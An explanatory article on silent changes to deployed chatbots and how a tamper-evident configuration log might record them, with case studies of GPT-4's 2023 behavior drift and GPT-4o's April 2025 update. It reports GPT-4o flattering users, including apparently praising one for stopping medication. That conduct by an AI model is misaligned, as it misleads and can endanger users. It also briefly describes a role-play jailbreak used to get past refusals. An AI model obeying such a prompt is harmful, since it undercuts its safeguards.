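# Unannounced changes to deployed chatbots, and what a configuration log would have shown

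## What makes up a deployed chatbot, and what a configuration log records

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is an online service built around a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company that runs the service, the provider, writes instructions for the model, decides which version of it answers, connects it to search engines and other software, and screens its input and output. All of this sits on the provider's servers, where the provider can change any of it without changing the product's name. In April 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of its model under the existing name GPT-4o. The instructions for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were also edited in February and May of that year.

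The serving configuration is everything the provider sets that shapes a chatbot's answers. Changes to it are one cause of behavior drift, a change over time in how a service answers the same prompts. A user who notices drift usually cannot tell which part of the configuration changed, or whether any did. A configuration log, a public record with one dated entry for each change, would help users find out. The log is append-only, so the provider can add entries but cannot quietly alter or remove old ones.

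### From a message to an answer

When a user types a question into a chat window, the app sends it to the provider's servers with the name of a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version such as gpt-4-0613. Others are aliases, names without a date such as gpt-4, and the provider decides which snapshot each alias refers to on a given day. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest four times between June 24 and November 24, 2026.

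The date when an alias switched to a new snapshot can be hard to recover later. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when gpt-4o started pointing to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A reply gave a table of aliases and their targets but no dates for the switches. A name's format also doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot.

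Behind the snapshot's name lie the weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how probable the model makes each next token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to modify a deployed model:

- fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples
- more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward
- distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another, usually larger one
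- quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and gives up some precision
- a new system prompt, which leaves the weights as they were.

The system prompt is the provider's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages, so the model never receives the ibuprofen question by itself. Prompt-building code assembles the full text for each request. It fetches the system prompt, may add the date or the user's saved preferences, and may condense older messages when a conversation grows long. This code deserves as much attention as the prompt file because it can insert sentences that the file does not contain. For example, OpenAI's interface for building agents has an optional feature that gives the model periodic reminders of the current time. Another feature, compaction, condenses the context and has run in the background by default since October 30, 2026.

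Memory adds notes from the user's earlier conversations. If those notes include the name of the tablets, the answer about ibuprofen may be quite different. The notes are too personal for a public log, but the rules for using them are part of the serving configuration. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes one such rule in its August 27 entry. Temporary chats ignore memory, custom instructions and plugins by default, but users can now choose otherwise when they start one.

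A router may then pick the model. OpenAI says GPT-5.1 Auto will "route each query to the model best suited for it", as quoted by the developer Simon Willison in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. GPT-5.1 Instant also has an adaptive mode that determines when it reasons before responding, so both the router and this mode can affect how much reasoning a question gets. The technology news site The Decoder reports that many users found the routing opaque when it first launched. In a later version of the menu, OpenAI put the automatic switch under the heading "Configure".

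A model's settings also affect its output. For each next token, the model computes a score for every candidate, and the server converts the scores to probabilities and draws one candidate at random according to them. Temperature, T, controls the conversion by giving a candidate with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73 percent chance at T = 1 and an 88 percent chance at T = 0.5, with the same weights and prompt. Another setting, top_p, limits the draw to the most probable candidates. Reasoning effort controls how much working the model does before it answers. Developers can adjust some of these settings for some models, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top_p, so OpenAI controls both.

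The model may also use tools, most often web search, in which case its answer depends on what the search covers. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of several existing models, whose web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. The ibuprofen question could return different pages in these configurations than in the ordinary versions. The last component is the filters, which check messages and answers and can block them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation when an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions.

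A fixed model name covers only part of this chain. Anthropic guarantees that the weights stay the same for the lifetime of a model ID, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change around them, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. According to its documentation, such an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly. OpenAI had a more serious case in September 2026, when it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that developers who used images rerun their evaluations.

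*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) offers some evidence on how often services change without notice. For more than four months, researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses where software can reach a particular model) at 10 providers. Each request asked for a single token and the probabilities behind it, and a shift in those probabilities counted as a likely change. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37, so the count reveals little about the best-known closed chatbots. The method also needs token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not provide. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details about earlier suspected changes, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

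### How an append-only log works

The design comes from web security. A browser uses a certificate, a file signed by a certification authority, to check that it has reached the right bank. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's address to somebody else, the browser will accept it. *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962; Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that authorities enter all certificates in public logs, where the bank could find any it had not ordered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) revised the protocol and noted that the mechanism could log "any form of binary data". Its later uses include logging software binaries and AI models, according to Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*.

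The basic tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a digest, here a fingerprint of 32 bytes. The digest changes if any bit of the file changes, and it does not disclose the contents. A provider could simply publish a list of digests, but then a reader would need the whole list to check that nothing in it had changed. A Merkle tree gets round this. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, stands for the entire log. RFC 6962 gives two formulas:

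- leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
- node = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

The sign || means that the pieces are joined end to end. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

Imagine a chatbot log with four entries: the weights at launch (e1), a system prompt (e2), a router setting (e3) and a revised system prompt (e4). With H for SHA-256, the tree looks like this:

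```
              R
           /     \
        N12       N34
       /   \     /   \
      L1   L2   L3   L4
      |    |    |    |
      e1   e2   e3   e4

L1  = H(0x00 || e1), and likewise for L2, L3 and L4
N12 = H(0x01 || L1 || L2)
N34 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
R   = H(0x01 || N12 || N34)
```

The log operator signs the root R together with the time and the number of entries. The result is called the signed tree head, and the operator cannot later deny having issued it.

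An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For e3, the proof consists of two hashes, L4 and N12. The reader hashes e3 to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, and combines N12 with N34. If the result equals the R in the signed tree head, e3 is in the log.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a reader kept the tree head from when the log had three entries, with the root H(0x01 || N12 || L3). After adding a fourth entry, the operator sends N12, L3 and L4. The reader recomputes the old root from N12 and L3, and the new root from all three hashes. If the operator had replaced e2 with a different text in the meantime, L2 and N12 would have changed, and the operator could find no set of hashes that fits both roots.

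These proofs stay small because each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. Twenty doublings give 2^20, or 1,048,576, so an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up about 640 bytes, compared with 32 million bytes for the full list of digests. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit for consistency proofs of log2(n) hashes, rounded up, plus one, where n is the number of entries. For a million entries, the limit is 21 hashes.

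The log does not evaluate its entries, so it is useful only if somebody reads them. The readers, called monitors, are usually programs. In RFC 9162, a monitor repeatedly fetches the latest signed tree head, verifies the signature, downloads the new entries, looks for any that concern it, and confirms that the entries produce the signed root. Filippo Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to adding such a log to an ordinary web service, compares an unmonitored log to a backup that nobody ever restores.

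Entries can also arrive late. A certificate log issues a signed promise to add each accepted certificate within a set period, the maximum merge delay. The log may also serve a tree head as old as that period, so according to Laurie and colleagues, a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before it is visible, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. If a chatbot log had the same delays, a provider could introduce and withdraw a system prompt in one afternoon before the log showed it.

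A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to users and the other to monitors. In RFC 6962, Laurie and colleagues expected that people could detect this efficiently by comparing roots. RFC 9162, however, leaves the means of comparison outside the protocol, and under it clients must treat each log as a trusted third party. Valsorda addresses this problem with witnesses. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof. His example service, a directory of encryption keys, requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses. A chatbot log would need something similar, since the provider would probably run the log of its own conduct.

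### A specimen entry and three types of log

No standard format exists for a chatbot's entries. An invented one, for a small edit to a system prompt, might look like this:

| Field | Specimen value | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 2026, 14:05 UTC | Compare with the date of complaints or odd test results |
| Component | System prompt, consumer app | Narrow down the cause |
| Old digest | 7c1e…90b4 | Link to the previous entry for this component |
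| New digest | e25a…13fd | Identify the new version exactly |
| Readable text | Added: "Keep answers under 150 words unless asked for more." | Judge the likely effect |
| Share of traffic | 5 percent | Explain why only some users see a difference |
| Approver | Release manager, consumer products | Know who answers for the change |

The old digest in an entry should equal the new digest in the previous entry for the same component and the same share of users. If it does not, a change between the two entries went unlogged.

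Deciding which changes to log is harder than designing the log entry. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that the serving configuration behind an endpoint can shift continuously among many distinct states while the provider considers the model unchanged. If the log recorded every such state, a new system prompt could be hard to find among thousands of routine entries. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a three-part test, based on behavior, for when a change after release should be disclosed. Such a test would keep the log readable, but someone would have to measure a change's effect before anyone outside heard of it.

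How useful an entry is also depends on the type of log. A digest-only log shows that a component changed and when, but not what it contains. In the specimen, the row with the readable text would be missing, but a reader would still learn that the system prompt changed at 14:05 for one user in twenty. If someone later extracted the full prompt from the chatbot, anyone could hash that text and compare it with the entry, though a single misplaced space would prevent a match. A digest is much less informative for weights, because light fine-tuning and an entirely new model both produce a new digest, and the digests don't show which of the two happened. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that a model's identity does not by itself establish that the model is trustworthy.

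A readable log also publishes the text of components that people can read, such as system prompts. For weights, it adds little to a digest-only log, since nobody can tell how a model behaves by reading billions of numbers. Providers may also hesitate to put text into a record that they can never edit. Valsorda addresses a similar problem in his key directory by putting only hashes in the log and serving the original keys separately. A chatbot provider could do the same with prompts. If it later withdrew a prompt, the digest would remain, and anyone could see that a text was missing.

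Both of these types depend on the provider to make the entry. Neither proves that the servers ran the logged configuration, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes the same objection to records of model outputs on blockchains. An enforced log addresses this by preventing the servers from putting a configuration into service without an entry. The design again follows the web, where RFC 6962 instructs browsers and other clients to reject any certificate that lacks a log's signed promise. A browser can check the certificate because it receives it, but a chatbot user receives only the answer, so the check has to happen on the provider's machines.

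*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes how this might work. The critical software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can issue signed evidence of the code it has loaded. That evidence binds together digests of the weights, the sampler's settings, the serving code and the policies for steering and filtering output, along with a time. The provider signs each policy change and records it in a tamper-evident log, and authorized auditors check the running configuration against the declared policy. A consumer chatbot would also need to include its system prompt and router, which are the easiest parts to change. Enforcement guarantees that a bad system prompt leaves a trace but doesn't improve the prompt, and the log may not be readable, since it may contain only digests.

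### Applying a log to past episodes

None of the chatbots in the episodes from 2023 to 2026 had a configuration log. Even in 2026, when *Silent Updates* examined nine AI providers, public documentation and ordinary access were generally insufficient to verify that the model someone had evaluated was the one in service. What a log would have revealed is therefore a counterfactual, and the answer varies with the type of log one assumes. Four questions make it definite enough to argue about:

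1. Did the log cover the part that changed? A log of weights and prompts would have no entry for a change in the router.
2. When would the entry have appeared? In an enforced log it comes before the change. Otherwise it depends on the merge delay and on how promptly the provider reports, and a change that an employee makes without permission may never get an entry.
3. Could a reader have understood it? One added sentence in a system prompt is easy to follow, and a new digest for the weights is not.
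4. Would anyone have acted on it? A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so a strange one stands out. Outsiders have no such list of the changes a chatbot provider intended, and often the most they could do with an entry is run their tests again.

The chronology of an episode needs five times: when the change went live, when the log entry would have appeared, when someone first publicly reported a difference, when the provider explained it, and when the provider introduced a fix. The fix is often a rollback, a return to an earlier configuration. The time of the log entry is hypothetical, but the other four come from the public record, where that record is good enough.

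The detection gap is the time between the change going live and the first public report, and it limits how much warning a log could have given. If users complain after two hours and the entry takes a day to appear, the log gives no warning. An entry identifying the changed component may still save people days of guessing while they wait for the provider to explain.

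## GPT-4 in 2023: a model name moved to a new version

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could select it in the app, and developers admitted from a waitlist could build it into their own software through OpenAI's application programming interface (API). By early summer, many enthusiasts were sure it had become worse. OpenAI denied weakening it, and the evidence against the company was mostly anecdotal.

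Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They published the results in July as *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and revised the paper in October, adding tasks and a fairer test of whether the models could identify prime numbers.

### Two snapshots, eight tasks

The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which leaves little to chance. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one wins 99.995 percent of the time at that setting. The revised paper covers eight tasks, and GPT-4's results moved in both directions:

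| Task | What counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, 100 | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey, 1,506 questions | Any opinion given | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems, 50 | Code passed the tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
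| Multi-step questions, through an agent | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles, 467 | Exact match | about 25% | 27.4% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. The March version was usually right, while the June version mostly answered that there was exactly one.

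Both arithmetic prompts told the model to think step by step, since models tend to do better on such problems when they write out their reasoning first. In March, this instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy on primes by 24.4 points, from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. In June, it made a difference of 0.1 points, which the paper reports once as a gain and once as a loss. The June version had stopped showing any working. Its answers on primes averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of a bare "[No]", compared with 638.3 in March. On happy numbers, the gain from the instruction shrank from 56.6 points to 3.2, but without the instruction the June version did slightly better than the March one, at 32 percent against 27.

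The drop in programming scores came from formatting. Chen and colleagues asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in the markup that makes a chat window display it in a box, and the automatic judge rejected the result. After they stripped out everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70 percent of the problems, while the March version's score stayed at 52 percent. The first version of the paper included only the scores for the unstripped answers. According to *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an outside reader rescored the published answers and found 35 of 50 correct for June and 26 for March, the same 70 and 52 percent.

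On sensitive questions, the June version refused more often and gave fewer reasons. Its average answer shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and was often little more than an apology. It also more often resisted a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. The study used one that set up a story in which the chatbot played an amoral character. With this prompt, GPT-4 directly answered 78 percent of the questions in March and 31 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them in both months.

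Chen and colleagues suspected a common cause, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and tested this separately. On a prompt asking for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5 percent in March to 0.5 percent in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. A person would hardly notice this, but it would break a program that looks for the lowercase word. When the prompt told the model not to say "sorry" or call itself an AI model, it complied 74 percent of the time in March and 19 percent in June. GPT-4 could still remove quotation marks or add a comma to each word about as well as before, but its accuracy at doing both together fell by 24 points.

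The agent task doesn't fit this explanation. The agent is a program that lets the model search Wikipedia in several steps, and it requires each reply to be in a fixed format. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but didn't use the format, so the agent reported an error. The June version was much better at following the format, which is a counterexample to any general claim that GPT-4 stopped following instructions.

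GPT-3.5's accuracy on primes moved in the opposite direction, rising from 7.4 to 86.8 percent in the first version of the study. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the conclusion that the number was prime, so the researchers scored the answer as wrong. In June it reasoned first, so at least part of the jump came from the order in which the model wrote its answer and reasoning.

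The study also has a modest control for chance. GPT-3.5's answers to 27 percent of the opinion survey questions changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, the answers differed on 2.8 percent of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0 percent for the June snapshot, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

### Primes, composites and a dispute about the test

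Most of the publicity went to a result that is no longer in the paper. The first version tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Digital Trends, a technology site, reported the counts as 488 correct answers in March and 12 in June. Fortune (2023) wrongly reported that the researchers had asked repeatedly about a single number, 17077.

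The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected within days that a test with only primes can't distinguish a model that checks for factors from one that always answers "prime". They therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023). The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default guess had changed.

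Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and its behavior, or what it does in response to a particular prompt. According to them, a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which companies never repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning comes afterward, costs much less, happens regularly, and can bring out or suppress a capability. One would therefore expect behavior to change between snapshots while capabilities stay roughly the same, and they saw nothing in the study that contradicted this.

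Chen and colleagues responded in October with a balanced set. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn uniformly from the same range. On this set, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June score is almost exactly what the critics' account predicts. A model that always says "composite" gets all 500 composites right and all 500 primes wrong, for 50 percent. The June version correctly identified 12 primes and made one mistake on the composites, so it got 499 + 12 = 511 of the 1,000 numbers right. The paper gives the share of numbers that the June version labeled composite as 49.9% + 48.8% = 99.7%, but the correct sum is 98.7 percent.

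The March version's results are harder to explain as pure guessing. It classified 840 of the 1,000 numbers correctly, and if 488 of those were primes, the other 352 were composites, which a model that always said "prime" would have got wrong. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had found that the same snapshot labeled nearly every composite number as prime.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of composites. About 82 percent of the composite numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about one composite in twenty passes that filter. They therefore tested only the hardest cases, such as 1,147 (31 × 37), while Chen and colleagues used mostly easy ones.

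The last digit is enough to identify every even number and every multiple of 5 as composite. These make up about 67 percent of the composites in this range, or about 337 in a sample of 500. The March version got 352 right. A model that answered "composite" for these numbers and "prime" for all others would score about 84 percent on the balanced set and get all of the critics' composites wrong. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it would reconcile the two results without assuming that either team made an error.

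The transcripts in the revised paper are also compatible with it. Asked about 4323, the March version listed possible factors one by one and wrote that 4323 / 3 was "1441 with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. It made the same mistake with 11, which goes in 393 times, and concluded that the number was prime. The answer didn't depend on the written divisions, even though they look like a calculation. Other transcripts show better working. For example, a second run on 19997, the number Narayanan and Kapoor had used as their example of pretended checking, produced a quotient for each possible factor up to 139.

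How much GPT-4 declined on this task depends heavily on which numbers one asks about:

| Numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites drawn uniformly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites with no factor below 30 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Whole numbers picked at random | about 73% | about 89% |

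The first two rows are measurements by Chen and colleagues, and the third follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's description. The last row applies the measured error rates to ordinary numbers in this range, only 11 percent of which are prime. The June version does better on those numbers because "composite" is usually the right guess.

The critics seem right that the study gives no evidence of lost capability. James Zou, who co-wrote it, didn't claim otherwise, and in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* he called it very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. But the study does show that their behavior changed a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that this can hurt users as much as a real decline. For example, extra markup around the generated code could break a user's program even if the code itself had improved.

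### How silent was the change?

According to the study's abstract, it was opaque when and how OpenAI updated its models. For the API, OpenAI had announced the date publicly. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), dated June 13, introduced the snapshot gpt-4-0613 and said that the alias gpt-4 would switch to it on June 27. Tech.co (2023) reported the date the day after the announcement. Developers who needed more time could stay on the March version by requesting gpt-4-0314. Chen and colleagues could compare the two snapshots only because OpenAI still offered both.

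OpenAI's post called gpt-4 and the other aliases "the stable model names", although only the names were stable. A developer who took the phrase at face value would have chosen a name whose underlying model was about to change.

In its June post, OpenAI said little about how GPT-4 had changed. It described gpt-4-0613 as an updated and improved model that could call functions, meaning it could produce structured requests for other software to carry out. It did not mention shorter answers, more refusals or markup around code. Willison linked to the post the day it came out and was most excited about function calling and a version of GPT-3.5 that accepted four times as much text as before, at a tenth of GPT-4's price. By July 20, Willison (2023) had suggested that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here". He was skeptical that GPT-4 had declined at all, and thought people were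 noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

OpenAI added a note to its post the same day. It conceded that some tasks might get worse with a new version even when most metrics improved, and recommended pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of the alias. It promised not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. It also extended support for the March snapshots, which it had planned to retire on September 13, 2023, until at least June 13, 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized the short lifetimes, because researchers can't reproduce a result once the snapshot behind it is gone. (OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models.)

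OpenAI could also edit the announcement. The main text is dated June 13 but now gives the later retirement date, which the company apparently didn't choose until July. Readers can learn the original plan only because the added note mentions it.

This evidence doesn't show what happened inside ChatGPT, because the snapshots and the June 27 switch applied to the API. The app had its own model menu, without dated names. Many of the complaints came from people who used the app, and some predated the June snapshot. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the OpenAI employee Logan Kilpatrick denied in May that the underlying models had changed without official announcements. Users of the app had no way to check this. If he was right, the June update cannot have caused the earliest complaints.

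In late 2022 and early 2023, ChatGPT users could to some extent tell when the model had changed. In December 2022, OpenAI announced in its release notes a model that was less likely to refuse questions, and the app displayed "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" at the bottom of the screen. The notes also listed two updates in January 2023 and another in February. After GPT-4 launched in March, the notes for the rest of 2023 cover plugins, voice, images and a longer login period, but no entry gives the date of a change to the GPT-4 model.

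The notes aren't a reliable archive either. In the current entry for July 19, 2023, OpenAI is doubling the GPT-4 limit for Plus subscribers to 40 messages every three hours. Blockchain.News (2023), summarizing the same notes that summer, gave the new limit as 50. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Increases GPT-4 Message Cap To 50 For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2023) also gave it as 50, up from 25. The 40 in the current entry isn't double the old limit. Someone at OpenAI probably lowered the number when the limit changed later and left the date alone. The edit is trivial, but an append-only log would have prevented it.

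### The complaints about a lazy GPT-4

On November 6, 2023, OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor that could take in much longer texts. Later that month users began to call GPT-4 lazy, saying it gave partial answers, left code unfinished or told them to do the work themselves. Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’* collected examples, including one from Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who on November 28 had rerun some of his earlier analyses. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot* reports that some users blamed the new Turbo model and suspected OpenAI of restricting it on purpose.

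OpenAI used its ChatGPT account on X to acknowledge the complaints about GPT-4 getting lazier. It wrote, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th" (OpenAI, 2023), and added that the laziness wasn't intentional, that model behavior can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. An archived copy of the post, from December 8 at 4:24 UTC, confirms the wording that news sites quoted.

The post explained little, and users replied with questions. One asked how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed it, and another asked whether OpenAI was sure. A third wondered whether a model that knows the date and imitates people might do less work in winter. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said it didn't think the model had "somehow changed itself" and that the differences could be subtle. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT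 with GPT-4* adds that they might affect only some prompts and take a long time to notice.

The post implies that OpenAI updated the model on November 11, less than three weeks before Mollick's tests, but the ChatGPT release notes have no entry for that date. The Decoder takes the post to be about GPT-4 Turbo, which was five days old on that date. The update could have been a small correction or a switch to a new model for ChatGPT's users. The post doesn't specify which, so it is consistent with the users' theory and also with OpenAI having done nothing wrong.

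OpenAI never gave a cause in these posts. In early February 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy, as reported by Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*. (The article also attributes the December statement to Altman, but it came from the ChatGPT account.)

### What a log would have recorded

The two episodes have rather different chronologies:

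| | Alias switch | "Lazy" GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change goes live | June 27, 2023, as scheduled | Unknown; possibly November 11, 2023 |
| Log entry | June 27 | November 11, if that update was the cause |
| First public report | Complaints from about May; measurements in July | November 28 or earlier |
| Provider's explanation | June 13, with more on July 20 | December 8, without a cause |
| Fix | Old snapshot available throughout | By early February 2024, according to Altman |

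A log would have added little for API users in June. It would have covered the alias, but the entry would have appeared two weeks after the announcement. It could have confirmed that the switch took place and at what hour, which is useful because plans change. OpenAI later had to correct its November launch post about a planned move of the alias gpt-3.5-turbo. The entry would have shown that gpt-4 now meant gpt-4-0613, but not what the new weights did differently. Developers could not have learned about the markup around code from a digest. They could already rerun their tests on June 13 and pin the old snapshot if the new one failed.

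Even a digest-only log would have given ChatGPT users dates they didn't have for any changes to the model inside the app. People could then have checked whether the complaints from May followed a change. A log with no entries for that spring would have supported Kilpatrick's denial and Willison's suspicion that the novelty had worn off. If there was an entry, Chen and colleagues would have had a reason to test the app as well as the API. But a digest-only log couldn't have shown whether GPT-4 had lost a capability or only changed its default guess on primes, because either would have appeared as a new digest.

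The complaints in the fall are a better case for a log, because the absence of an entry might have been useful evidence. Suppose OpenAI was right and nothing changed between November 11 and December 8. A skeptical user could have acted as a monitor and searched all the entries between those dates for any about GPT-4 in ChatGPT. An inclusion proof wouldn't have been enough, since it can't show that an entry is absent. The user wouldn't have needed to read prompts or understand weights, so a digest-only log would have worked as well as a readable one for this purpose.

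The log would have to be complete, however. OpenAI referred only to "the model", which could mean the weights alone. Its statement could be true even if a new system prompt, a stricter filter or a lower limit on answer length had made the chatbot seem lazy. The statement is also compatible with the theory about winter. If the prompt-building code inserts the current date, the model receives different text every day although nobody has edited anything, and a log of the code would correctly show no change. The log would also have to be enforced, or users would still have to take the company's word that it had reported every change.

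Testing from outside is a poor substitute for a digest, which has no minimum size of change it can detect. If a change affects one prompt in a hundred, a tester who tries 100 random prompts has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and needs about 300 to bring that down to 5 percent. This assumes that the tester recognizes a worse answer every time, which is optimistic when the same model gives different answers on different runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of drift since Chen and colleagues and finds that none states how small a change it could have detected. Without that number, a finding of "no difference" is hard to interpret. The paper calls Chen and colleagues' repeated survey runs the closest published counterpart to its own test for false alarms.

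It is less certain that anyone would have acted on a stretch of log with no entries. Some users had already decided that OpenAI was cutting costs, and they took its earlier denials as an insult to their intelligence. But Mollick and others who repeated old prompts could have stopped looking for a secret change in late November and instead compared saved answers from before and after November 11. OpenAI's staff presumably knew that date from the start, but they were still looking for the cause four weeks later.

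## GPT-4o in April 2025: a retrained model under the same name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the default model in ChatGPT. Over the next year the company retrained it several times without changing the name. An update in late April 2025 made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy, which users called "glazing", means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them.

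Some replies were comic, such as one quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as genius. Other replies could have done harm. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) described a screenshot that appeared to show ChatGPT telling a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

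Outsiders know much more about this episode than about GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI published two explanations, and the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### Five days in April

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on May 2. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

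Altman wrote on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day.

Users noticed quickly. By April 26, Altman had conceded that the new version "glazes too much", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) dates his recognition of the problem to the Friday. Detection therefore took about a day from the start of the rollout. Most of the screenshots that made the story famous followed over the weekend.

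But people had complained about flattery before the update. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) is dated April 21, three days before the rollout began. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* attributes the flattery to the previous update, on March 27. If that is right, the gap for the March change was up to 25 days. Altman's post on April 27 referred to "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so he didn't think the problem had started that week.

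The company had seen signs even earlier. In March, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

### A reward for pleasing the user

OpenAI makes such an update by further training. It fine-tunes a pre-trained base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training program scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behavior depends as much on how heavily each signal counts as on which signals are used.

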